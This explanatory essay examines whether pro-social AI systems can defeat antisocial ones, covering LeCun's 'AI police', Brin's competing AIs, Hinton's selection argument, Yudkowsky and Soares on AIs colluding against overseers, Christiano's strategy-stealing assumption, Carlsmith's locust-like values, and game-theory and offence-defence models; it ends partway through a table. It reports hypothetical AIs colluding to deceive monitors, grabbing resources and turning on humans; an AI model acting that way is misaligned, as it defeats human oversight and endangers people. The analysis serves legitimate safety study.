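# Can pro-social AI systems defeat antisocial ones? Competition and coalitions among AIs with opposed values

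## The question, the positions and the basic models

The question of whether pro-social AI systems can defeat antisocial ones arises in a world with many AI systems, built by different people for different purposes. Some will do harm, either because people built them for fraud or attacks or because training gave them aims their makers did not want. One view is that well-behaved systems will keep the harmful ones in check, much as spam filters block junk mail. Another is that competition will favour the most ruthless systems. Both views draw on older ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from evolutionary biology, where researchers have long studied how self-sacrificing creatures can survive among selfish ones.

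An AI system is pro-social if it gives weight to the interests of those outside its own group and will sacrifice some of its own goals to respect them. It is antisocial if it exploits or harms others whenever doing so advances its goal. An antisocial system need not be malicious, and it may behave perfectly for years, as long as good behaviour serves its goal better.

The words "outside its own group" matter because agents can cooperate closely with one another and still harm everyone else, as the members of a price-fixing cartel do. Suppose two trading agents do each other a favour. Each favour leaves the giver 1 worse off, the partner 3 better off and some outsider 4 worse off. After one exchange, each agent is 2 better off and the outsiders are 8 worse off in total. An observer who looked only at the pair would see exemplary cooperation. So an experiment in which AI agents work well together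 is evidence that they can coordinate, but the same ability makes a hostile coalition (a group of agents that act together against others) dangerous.

"Prevail" is also ambiguous. It can mean winning a direct contest, either by disabling the other side or by taking what both wanted. It can mean maintaining or increasing the pro-social share of running AI systems over time. Or it can mean keeping the other side's harm within bounds, regardless of who wins or how many systems each side has. One kind of success can occur without the others. Email filters have never beaten spammers or reduced their numbers, yet most people's inboxes are usable. Conversely, pro-social systems could make up 99% of all AI systems and still fail if the remaining 1% could do harm that nobody can undo.

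### The case that good systems will hold the bad ones in check

Yann LeCun, who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the optimistic case in several versions. The oldest is a Facebook post that Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun wrote that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing resources, the narrow system would win because it could put everything into the fight, while its enemy had to spend part of its effort on taking over the world. LeCun put the post between tags that marked it as not really serious, and Muehlhauser did not address the contest it described. He objected instead to the word "malevolent", because the worry was about systems that do damage as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The post still contains a real argument,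 that a specialist beats a generalist of equal strength in a direct contest, but it assumes that the two sides are equally strong and that the defender is ready in time.

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun denied that superhuman AI would arrive as a single event. He expected many groups to improve their systems gradually, and some to make theirs controllable and safe. If another system went rogue, it would be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". In his main example, a hostile government's AI tries to persuade American voters but has to go through each voter's own AI assistant, which is at least as smart and files the message as spam.

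Fridman pressed LeCun on nuclear weapons, where it mattered a great deal who built them first. LeCun answered that AI would bring no such moment, since knowledge in the industry spreads too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. He said that others reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months. He expected that there would be people with bad intentions, but that they would not have better technology than people with good ones. He also described the history of technology as a cat-and-mouse game of advance and countermeasure, which amounts to claiming that harm can be contained rather than eliminated.

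LeCun has kept to this position since. At a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva in July 2025, he argued that open-source AI is safer because it fosters diversity, letting users choose among many systems and so choose their own biases, as they do with newspapers (Observer, *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension*, 2025). In autumn 2026, *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) relayed an interview in which LeCun said he was not at all concerned about recent incidents with AI agents, including the July intrusion of OpenAI's agents into the platform Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people told them to do, inside badly designed sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) that leaked. If he is right about that case, the missing safeguard was competent engineering by people rather than a guardian AI, so the case does little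 to support the idea of AI police.

David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained as a physicist, reaches a similar hope without relying on any AI being good. His 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* argues that only one method has ever restrained powerful humans, which is making them compete under rules in courts, markets, science and elections. He would do the same with AI. Each powerful system should be a separate individual with a registered name and a kernel in one identifiable piece of hardware that clients and rivals can query. These individuals should be roughly equal in strength and earn rewards, such as memory, processing power or access to physical resources, for detecting and denouncing one another's misdeeds. People, institutions and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity.

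The scheme's appeal is that AIs watching other AIs keep pace with them as both become more clever, whereas a human regulator does not. In a companion post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added that systems that grow and also act benevolently should get to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that competition stays even. He conceded there that some system would try to cheat and become a monopolist, and he ended the WIRED essay by admitting that he does not know whether the scheme will work. In a short essay written in January 2026, Brin (2026) repeated his claim that reciprocal competition is the only method that ever tamed human predators.

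Brin's proposal is a form of enforcement, meaning any arrangement that penalizes exploitation. Denouncing an AI achieves little if it has grown much stronger than the rest, and if the AIs gain more from staying silent than from the reward for reporting one another, they form a cartel.

### The case that competition rewards the ruthless

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, set out a selection argument in his 2024 Romanes Lecture at the University of Oxford. According to Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, Hinton argued that when superintelligent systems compete, the one that can grab the most resources becomes the smartest, so competition pushes the most intelligent systems towards aggression. Suppose one of two chatbots is slightly more self-interested than the other. It secures a few more data centres, learns more with the extra computing power,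 and is then better placed to secure the next data centre. The small difference in self-interest compounds, even if nobody designed either chatbot to dominate.

Which AI systems gain share depends on how they acquire data centres. The greedier system wins if systems can seize data centres, or if owners give them to whichever system earns most. If owners instead give them to the system they trust, greed is a disadvantage as long as the owners can detect it.

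Hinton has recently attributed the selection pressure on AI to competition between companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported a May 2026 talk in which Hinton compared the race between AI firms to the millions of years of conflict that made early humans loyal to their own band and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He thought a commercial race for capability would likewise produce beings that are not nice to us. His tribal example raises the cartel problem again, because selection between groups can make the same animal intensely cooperative within its group and antisocial towards outsiders.

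Yet Hinton has also proposed guardian AIs. According to an unofficial summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he suggested in a lecture at Queen's University in January 2026 that we build superintelligent systems that care for people as mothers care for babies. He added that these systems would have to police the bad ones, since humans could not, and called the proposal not very good. He and LeCun therefore both envisage good AIs policing bad ones, but Hinton has publicly disagreed with LeCun's optimism, as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* recorded, and put the chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years at about 20%. They differ over whether anyone is on course to build such guardians, and Hinton's selection argument gives a reason to doubt that the guardians would keep their share once they existed.

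John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects to the plan on engineering grounds. His *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) borrows a joke about asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Tokyo and applies it to proposals in which one AI oversees another, two AIs debate, or one partly trustworthy AI helps to design the next. Wentworth argues that such plans are brittle because something unforeseen always goes wrong. If the overseeing AI misses the error, people cannot recover from it, because they use that AI precisely where they cannot notice the problem themselves.

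Readers of the essay objected that engineers routinely build reliable machines out of unreliable parts. If an AI misbehaves dangerously in 10% of cases and a second AI misses the misbehaviour in 10% of those, both fail together in 1% of cases, provided that the failures are independent. But if both systems come from similar training and share a blind spot, the joint failure rate can stay near 10%. Other commenters added that ordinary safety engineering deals with random faults, whereas an AI working against its overseer chooses when and how to fail, which makes the problem one of security.

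The other objection is close to Brin's. Weaker parties routinely do better when stronger ones compete for their favour, as customers do with rival firms, voters with rival politicians and small states with superpowers. Splitting a given amount of AI capacity between rivals adds no dangerous capacity, and it lets humans support the more helpful rival. Wentworth answered that this works only while human support is worth having, and compared humanity to a fly beside two fighting Godzillas. He also narrowed his claim in the discussion, saying that he mostly objects to plans that make one AI's protection against another the primary safeguard. That leaves room for it as one safeguard among several.

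Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect AIs to collude once they are smart enough to matter, as they explain in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the proposal to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping the factions at odds and paying informers from a treasure chest, which works until the sociopaths realise that they can take the chest. They also argue that every added AI brings new points of failure, since a monitor has to be clever enough to see through the tricks of the system it watches, yet simple enough not to betray its owners itself. In their view, misaligned AIs that are helping humans would have the strongest reason to turn on them just as humans are about to obtain a superintelligence that really is on their side, because that would be the AIs'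 last chance to seize anything.

LeCun would not accept that argument's premise that everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same premise when they write that people who can't get good work out of one AI are unlikely to get it by adding more. This is a problem for Brin's proposal, since his informers may be as selfish as those they inform on, but it leaves open what would happen if some of the AIs were pro-social. Much of the public debate is about whether pro-social systems will exist, and only the rest is about whether they would prevail. On that second question, the parties disagree about how far ahead the strongest system gets, how similar the systems' failures are, and how long humans keep something that AIs need. Some optimists add that pro-social systems could copy whatever strategy served a hostile one, an idea known as strategy stealing.

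### One exchange, and many

The simplest model of the problem is the donation game. Two agents meet, and each decides whether to help the other. Helping costs the helper *c* and brings the other *b*, with *b* larger than *c*. An agent that pays is a cooperator, and one that takes the benefit without paying is a defector. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, an agent's own payoff is:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
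|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

An agent earns exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, because it saves the cost of helping. If both agents reason this way, they each get 0, although they would each have got 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An agent that switched to cooperation while the other kept defecting would drop from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to defection while the other kept cooperating would go from 2 to 3. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if each player always earns more by defecting, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

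A pro-social agent can escape this logic. If it values each unit the other gains at a fraction *a* of a unit of its own, it prefers to help when 3*a* exceeds 1. An agent that weighs others at more than a third of itself will therefore cooperate even in a single meeting with a stranger. Its values don't change the resource payoffs, so against a defector it still loses 1 unit while the defector gains 3. If resources decide which systems grow, cooperating puts it at a disadvantage. This is a simple example of the cost of restraint, which is the growth or power an agent gives up because its values forbid some profitable actions.

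Repetition changes the calculation for selfish agents too. Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so a relationship lasts ten rounds on average. An agent can now make its help conditional on what the other did before. The best-known rule is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then do whatever the other did in the previous one. The table gives the row agent's expected total when it meets the column agent.

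| | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Tit for tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always defect | 30 | 3 | 0 |

A defector that meets tit for tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas it would have earned 20 by playing tit for tat too. In general, if *w* is the chance of another round, mutual tit for tat earns each player 2/(1 − *w*) and defection earns 3, so cooperation does at least as well as defection when *w* is at least one third. That threshold is *c*/*b*, the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

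This result has limits that matter for AI. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because always defecting is still an equilibrium. Agents must also recognise each other from round to round, which is why Brin wants AIs to have names and addresses. If both agents know which round is the last, each does better by defecting in it, then in the round before, and so on back to the first. Any round could be the last if one agent can end the relationship permanently with a single attack.

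### Selection in a population

The agents in the models so far choose how to act, whereas in evolutionary models they follow fixed strategies, and the more successful strategies spread. AI systems can literally reproduce in this way when a firm runs more copies of the system that earns more and retires the one that earns less.

Replicator dynamics is the standard model for very large populations. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average. If *x* is the share of cooperators, *f* their average payoff and *m* the average payoff of everyone, the rate of change of *x* is

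*x* × (*f* − *m*).

If half the population cooperates in the one-shot game, a cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and earns 2, and meets a defector half the time and earns −1, for an average of 0.5. A defector earns 3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The population average is 1. The cooperators' share therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, and after a tenth of a unit of time it has fallen from 50% to 47.5%. It keeps falling towards zero from any starting mix. The average payoff falls too, from 1 at the halfway point to 0 when only defectors remain. Selection leaves the whole population worse off, defectors included, and Hinton's chatbots are in this position if grabbing alone decides which of them grow.

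When agents play ten rounds together and tit for tat replaces plain cooperation, the same equation has a tipping point. If a share *x* of agents plays tit for tat, they earn 20*x* − (1 − *x*) on average, and defectors earn 3*x*. The two are equal at *x* = 1/18, about 5.6%. Tit for tat spreads to the whole population if it starts above that share, and dies out if it starts below it, because its players then meet each other too rarely to make up for what they lose to defectors.

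Real populations are finite, and chance affects outcomes in small ones. The Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, models this effect. At each step, one agent is chosen at random, with probability proportional to its fitness, and a copy of it replaces another agent chosen at random.

In a model with ten agents, each agent's fitness is 1 plus a tenth of its average payoff, so payoffs influence which agents spread but don't determine it. If payoffs had no effect, a single newcomer would take over the population 10% of the time. In the one-shot game, a lone cooperator among nine defectors takes over in about 5% of runs, and a lone defector among nine cooperators does so in about 16%.

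Repeating the game reverses which strategy is more likely to take over. With payoffs averaged over the ten rounds of each relationship, a lone tit-for-tat player among nine defectors takes over in about 12% of runs, and a lone defector among nine tit-for-tat players in about 7%. The lone tit-for-tat player starts at a disadvantage because everyone it meets defects. But if it happens to be copied once or twice, it has partners to cooperate with, and selection then favours it.

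A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare alternative can invade it. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973. The common strategy must earn more against itself than a newcomer earns against the common strategy. If those payoffs are equal, the common strategy must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. In the one-shot game, defection is stable because a defector among defectors earns 0 while a cooperator among them earns −1, but cooperation is unstable because a defector among cooperators earns 3 while they earn 2 from each other.

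Over ten rounds, tit for tat easily keeps out defectors, because a defector earns only 3 against it while another tit-for-tat player earns 20. It is still not evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because unconditional cooperators earn 20 against tit for tat and against each other, exactly as tit for tat does. Nothing stops their numbers from growing by chance, and a defector earns 30 against each one it meets. A population can therefore lose its defences over a long period in which everyone cooperates and no defectors are present.

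With these numbers, whether tit for tat prevails depends on which of the three senses of "prevail" is meant. In a direct contest, it never outscores its opponent, and it loses to a defector by −1 to 3. But it can take over a large population from any starting share above 5.6%. It also limits harm, since a tit-for-tat player loses 1 point per relationship with a defector, while an unconditional cooperator loses 10.

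All of this assumes that the first betrayal does little harm. Suppose instead that the victim loses 100, as it might in a successful attack on a power grid, while the attacker still gains 3 and defectors, being on their guard, lose nothing to each other. Tit for tat then spreads only if it starts with more than about 85% of the population, because it retaliates as promptly as before but only after the damage is done.

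## Contests for power between blocs: size, growth and attack

In the basic models, single agents meet in pairs. Pro-social and antisocial AI systems might instead form two blocs, whose members pool their computing power, money and information. If the pro-social bloc starts out much larger, it seems it should stay ahead, because it can do whatever the smaller bloc does on a bigger scale. One version of this claim has been proved as a theorem, and most of the debate is about whether the theorem's assumptions would hold for real AI systems, which can grow at different speeds, refuse certain tactics and attack one another.

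### What a majority can guarantee

*Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (Jessica Taylor, 2017) works out how much of a contested prize a coalition can secure. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players picks an action, and the actions determine how the players split a fixed prize. The split can also depend on a fact about the world that no player knows in advance, such as which energy source will be cheapest. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. Taylor also required the game to be symmetric, meaning that if players swap actions, they swap shares, so no player starts with an advantage.

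Her main theorem covers a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1. If the coalition knows its opponents' policy (the probabilities with which they choose each combination of actions), it can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. A coalition with 90% of the players can therefore expect at least 90% of the prize.

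In the proof, the coalition copies its opponents' strategy. Suppose it has 90 players and faces 10 opponents. It divides into nine teams of ten, and each team independently draws its actions from the same probabilities that the opponents use. There are now ten teams of equal size that behave in statistically identical ways. Because the game is symmetric, each team's expected share is one tenth, so the coalition's is nine tenths. The coalition doesn't need to know which energy source will be cheapest, because each of its teams is as likely as its opponents to choose the right one.

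Taylor pointed out that her strategy doesn't need the majority to coordinate any better than its opponents. Players have to share their random choices only within a team of ten, and the opponents already do that among themselves. This matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, which might prevent the majority from coordinating in secret.

The guarantee is weaker when the coalition's size isn't a whole multiple of its opponents' size. A coalition with 60% of the players can fit only one full copy of its opponents' 40%, so under the theorem it is guaranteed half the prize. A reader of Taylor's post showed that this bound can't be improved in general, because in some games a coalition with almost two thirds of the players can get no more than half.

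A game with five players shows how a majority can win less than its share of the votes. Each player picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize equally. If all five pick the same colour, each gets a fifth. Suppose two players form a team and pick different colours. If the other three split two to one, one player from each side has the less popular colour, so each side gets half the prize. If the other three all pick the same colour, the team of two takes everything. So the three players can never get more than 50% of the prize, even though they have 60% of the votes.

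Minorities have no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, every player picks an action from a long list, say a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who picked the most popular number share the prize. A coalition with more than half the players can secretly agree on a random number. Each outsider has one chance in 1,000 of guessing it, so the coalition expects at least 99.9% of the prize. Any bloc with 51% of the players, whether pro-social or antisocial, could shut out its rivals this way.

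Even for a large majority, the theorem gives only an expected share. An expected share of 99% might mean that the hostile side always ends up with 1%, or that it has a 1% chance of taking everything, and the difference matters a great deal if the aim is to keep harm within bounds. Copying is also harder in practice than in the proof. Taylor noted that the right way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has, so the majority would have to copy its opponents' general method of turning a situation into a plan. She didn't know how to extract that method from their behaviour.

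### Copying a rival's strategy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, turned the idea into an informal principle in 2019. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with human ones, control the other 1%. One would hope that humans get about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. His strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of flexible influence.

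The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible. This shows only that the second player can't have an advantage, and neither player has to watch or imitate the other. Similarly, Christiano's assumption is about which strategies are available to humans, and doesn't require them to find out what a hostile AI is doing.

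Influence is flexible if its owner can decide later what to use it for. Money and computing power are flexible, whereas a factory that can make only paper clips is not. Flexibility matters because humans don't yet know what they want from the distant future. If they had to decide before they could compete, an AI with a simple, fixed goal would have a head start. Their uncertainty is only a small disadvantage if they can accumulate flexible resources first and choose later.

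Christiano himself listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several arise because some goals are easier to delegate than others. A developer can train an AI to increase a bank balance by rewarding it whenever the balance rises, but has no comparable measure of how well an AI looks after someone's real interests over twenty years. If AI systems work better when their results are easy to check, those with crude goals will be more capable for the same money. Institutions have a similar problem, and a group of agents may also coordinate more easily around a simple goal than a complicated one.

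Other failures arise because humans are physically and mentally fragile. An AI can keep running on backup hardware during an epidemic that would kill its opponents' human allies. A hostile system might also manipulate people into wanting different things, and some values may be easier to argue for than others. People could protect themselves by retreating to sealed bunkers and cutting off outside information, but most would hate to live like that. They care about many things besides influence in the distant future, which puts them at a disadvantage against a rival that cares about nothing else.

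Recklessness can be an advantage too. All groups benefit if nobody takes actions that risk destroying the world, but a group with 1% of the resources has less reason to make sacrifices for that safety than a group with 99%. It may take risks that the larger group will not, or threaten to, and bargain for more than its share.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI, objected that AI systems can't be both obedient and fully competitive. Christiano wanted AI systems that respect their users' short-term preferences and stay under their control. But people make mistakes, and they can't recognise a superhuman strategy as a good one. An AI that defers to its user's mistakes will fall behind a rival that plans without such limits, and if the user can't understand the rival's strategy, it is unclear how the obedient AI could steal it.

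Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like wanting the AI to make money and keep its user in control of the money, rather than anything as specific as starting a car company. An AI could use everything it knew about which resources are valuable to pursue that. Dai thought this was much broader than the preferences Christiano had described elsewhere, and that the vagueness let Christiano use a narrow meaning to argue for safety and a broad one to argue for competitiveness. Christiano answered that the narrow descriptions applied to one step in training rather than to the finished system. Both worried that people would mishandle the future even with a loyal AI, for example by handing resources to an unaligned system because it seemed a good idea at the time.

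Dai later gave an example in which the assumption fails even though both sides care only about results and have the same moves. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and both losing at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning but otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, and if B passes too, a coin toss decides the winner.

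If A passes, B would press the button, since that is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while the coin toss is worth 1.5. A could then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A can expect 1.8 if it presses the button itself and gets 2 if it surrenders, so it surrenders, and B wins without taking any risk. Moving second wouldn't help A, because B would press the button at once and leave A with 1.2. A loses because it cares more than B does about avoiding disaster.

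The game violates Taylor's assumption of a fixed prize, because both players can lose everything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that if people had essentially solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources would be close to unit-sum, with a few notable exceptions. Others in the discussion defended the strategy-stealing assumption as a way of organising the problem. They argued that it can be useful even if it is false, as long as people who invoke it ask exactly how it fails and how much each failure matters.

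### Values that slow growth

In a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, focusing on the disadvantages that good values might have in themselves. He assumed that people had solved the technical problem of giving an AI good values. He set aside races that every participant would rather avoid, such as arms races, because better technology might help the parties make binding agreements.

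A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, and may turn down an advantageous strategy because it involves suffering or tyranny. It has to protect frail humans, and it may stop to reflect where a careless rival rushes ahead. Because it cares whether its successors share its values, it must check every copy or new version of itself, while an agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can multiply freely. Carlsmith was not much reassured by the success of liberal societies, because about a hundred years of history is a small sample of the possible ways to organise power.

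In an interview for ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith said he expected biological brains to account for a very small fraction of the computation in a technologically mature civilisation. If so, feeding and housing humans would take few of a pro-social bloc's resources, although defending them against attack might still take a lot.

Even a small disadvantage from restraint matters if it lowers the rate of growth. Suppose that a pro-social bloc has 90% of all resources and grows by 20% a year, while its rival has 10% and grows by 25%. The pro-social bloc starts out nine times as large, but each year that ratio is multiplied by 1.20/1.25 = 0.96. Even if the two never fight, the rival catches up when 9 × 0.96^*t* = 1, which happens after about 54 years. By then the pro-social bloc is almost 19,000 times as large as it was at the start.

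Starting with 99% instead of 90% makes the pro-social bloc eleven times as large relative to its rival, but only about doubles the time the rival needs to catch up, to 113 years. Narrowing the growth gap has a greater effect. If the rival grows by 21% a year instead of 25%, it needs about 265 years. If resources ran out and growth at the original rates stopped after 30 years, the pro-social bloc would still have about 73%.

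A one-off sacrifice is far less dangerous. If the pro-social bloc gives up a tenth of its resources once and then grows as fast as its rival, its share falls from 90% to 89% and stays there. Christiano made a similar point about people who care less than an unaligned AI about the distant future. He thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage but wouldn't change the basic dynamics. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive people of much of what they might have achieved.

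The majority can also use its size to police the rival. In the example with growth rates of 20% and 25%, removing 4% of the rival's resources each year would keep the ratio between the blocs constant if policing used none of the majority's resources. Suppose instead that the majority loses one unit of its own for every unit it removes. The table shows how much it would have to give up each year to stop the rival's share from rising further, depending on when it starts policing.

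| Policing begins | Rival's share | Yearly cost, as a share of the majority's resources |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 10% | 0.5% |
| After 20 years | 20% | 1.4% |
| After 33 years | 30% | 3.1% |
| After 44 years | 40% | 8.3% |
| After 54 years | 50% | Impossible |

The majority loses relatively little by policing early, because one unit is a much smaller share of its 90 units than of the rival's 10. Once the blocs are equal, each exchange shrinks both by the same proportion and can't offset the rival's faster growth. The calculation applies only if the majority can identify the rival's resources and is willing to take them, even if the rival has so far done nothing except grow.

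A pro-social bloc that grows more slowly because it spends part of its income on present pleasures could also avoid falling behind by reinvesting that income now and enjoying the proceeds later. Any agent that cares enough about the distant future can copy a fast-growing rival in this way, whatever it eventually wants to do with its resources. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with paper clips would behave alike until they started building. Patience doesn't remove every disadvantage, though. An agent that refuses to steal permanently gives up what it could have gained by theft, and checking that successors still share its values takes time and effort in every generation.

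Carlsmith's hardest case is a rival with "locust-like" values, meaning that it wants only growth. A paper-clip maximiser has to keep some resources to make paper clips, so it has a reason to avoid a wasteful race and might agree to a truce. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it has no reason to accept a truce because it loses nothing it values by racing.

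A model Dai used to describe races in space illustrates the difference. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They split the second galaxy in proportion to how much of the first each one burns, and each values whatever it has left. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns, and they split the second galaxy equally. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had agreed to an equal split without a race.

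If one player is instead a locust that burns everything it has, the other player's best response is to burn about 41% of its own resources. This wins it 29% of the new galaxy, and the locust gets the other 71%. Counting what the other player kept, it now has about 0.59 of a galaxy and the locust has 0.71, although they began as equals.

Greenblatt doubted that space would work like this. He thought, though he hadn't looked into it seriously, that a civilisation could launch an enormous number of probes at close to the speed of light with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more resources would hardly help. Dai replied that a player could still gain by sending more ships, including warships, instead of faster ones.

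A related reply is that defence may dominate in space, so that whoever reaches a resource first can hold it with little effort. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the probability of this at about 80%, mainly because attackers would have to send their forces a very long way, and estimated that ignoring locusts would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value. However, the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge. The same commenter gave a chance of around 40% that somebody could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people were that space warfare would favour the defender.

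He concluded that the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values. He found this frightening, because a power strong enough to enforce such a ban could also become totalitarian or stop all growth and experiment. He admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, since he could pick from all possible value systems the one most likely to beat good values, while a real rival might have scruples or vulnerabilities. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. Given Hinton's selection argument, it is an open question whether competition between AI companies would still move systems step by step towards locust-like values.

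### When attack is cheaper than defence

All these calculations use a bloc's resources to measure its strength, which can be misleading if one bloc attacks the other. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. A large bloc can protect both itself and its lead if prevention takes few resources, but if it takes enough of them, even a tiny bloc can do great damage.

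A defender usually has to protect many targets at once, while an attacker can choose one. Suppose a pro-social bloc has 99 units of force and its rival has 1. There are 100 vital targets, such as power stations and data centres, and the bloc must station 1 unit at each to stop an attack by the rival's whole force. It can guard only 99 of them, so if the rival can find out which one is unguarded, it can attack that target successfully despite being outnumbered 99 to 1. The bloc could do better by moving its forces quickly or making sure that no single target is vital.

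The attacker can also keep trying. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attack, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%. After 1,000 attempts, at least one success is almost certain. An AI system may lose very little from a failed attack if nobody can trace it, whereas the defender may not recover from its first failure.

Destroying something is often easier than protecting it. An attacker that wants to take a data centre has to capture it intact, but one that only wants to weaken its opponent can cut the power. This is another difference between real conflict and Taylor's games, in which the shares always add up to 1 and no player can destroy the prize. If both blocs lose half of their resources in a war, their relative shares stay the same, but the humans whom one of them was protecting may be dead. The weaker side can also use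 a credible threat to start such a war as a bargaining tool.

The policing calculation shows how the balance limits the value of size. It assumed that the majority spends one unit to remove one unit from its rival. If the majority has to spend ten units instead, a bloc with 90% of the resources can't hold its share by policing. It is only nine times as large as its rival, so it would lose a greater fraction of its resources than the rival does. A bloc with 99% could hold its share, because it is 99 times as large. In this model, policing can preserve the majority's share only if the number of units it spends to remove one of the rival's is smaller than the ratio of its size to the rival's.

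Pro-social defenders may also have to wait, because a law-abiding bloc normally needs evidence of wrongdoing before it may seize a rival's computers or shut down its systems. An antisocial bloc can use that time to prepare. In the growth example, waiting 20 years lets the rival double its share. Copying the rival's strategy does not help if the strategy is a surprise attack that leaves nobody able to respond. The pro-social bloc could in principle use its greater resources to strike first, but it would have to know that the rival existed and be certain enough of its intentions, since a bloc that attacked every potential enemy on suspicion would no longer be pro-social.

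Defenders do have some advantages. They can inspect their own systems freely, repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and share information with allies. LeCun argues that a specialist beats an equally strong generalist, which would also favor defenders. How these advantages compare with the attacker's depends on the technology and on how much each side has invested in it.

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that greater investment by both sides often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground invasion, a small defending army leaves gaps along a long border. As both armies grow, the attacker gains enough troops to exploit those gaps, but eventually the defender has enough to close them. They argued that a similar pattern could arise when both sides search software for security flaws.

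A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender have equally good tools, so each finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
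| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Software is in the most danger when the tools for finding flaws are moderately good. An attacker with poor tools rarely finds anything, and when tools are excellent, the defender has already repaired nearly everything the attacker could find. Better AI can therefore make software less safe for a while, even if both sides have equal access to it. Slowing progress partway could leave everyone at the most dangerous point.

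A larger bloc can improve its odds by investing more than its rival. If the defender has a 99% chance of finding each flaw and the attacker has a 50% chance, the attacker gets in only about 5% of the time. But the defender's advantage depends on flaws being limited in number and quick to repair. Every new program brings new flaws, and hospitals or power companies may take months to install a repair. Weaknesses in the human body are even harder to fix, so a bloc with almost impregnable software may still be unable to protect the people who depend on it.

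## Evolutionary models: when cooperators withstand defectors

Pro-social and antisocial AI systems may share one population and interact with whoever they meet, rather than form blocs, while companies and users run more copies of the systems that do well. If meetings are random, unconditional cooperators die out in such a population. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five mechanisms that can prevent this. Each directs help towards cooperators, and each works only if the benefit of helping is large enough compared with what the helper loses.

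### Five rules, and what they require of AI agents

| Mechanism | Cooperation can evolve if | With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 | Counterpart among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | *r* > *c*/*b* | Relatedness above 1/3 | Copies of one model |
| Direct reciprocity | *w* > *c*/*b* | Chance of another round above 1/3 | Lasting identities |
| Indirect reciprocity | *q* > *c*/*b* | Chance of knowing a reputation above 1/3 | Public records |
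| Network reciprocity | *b*/*c* > *k* | Fewer than 3 partners each | Limited contacts |
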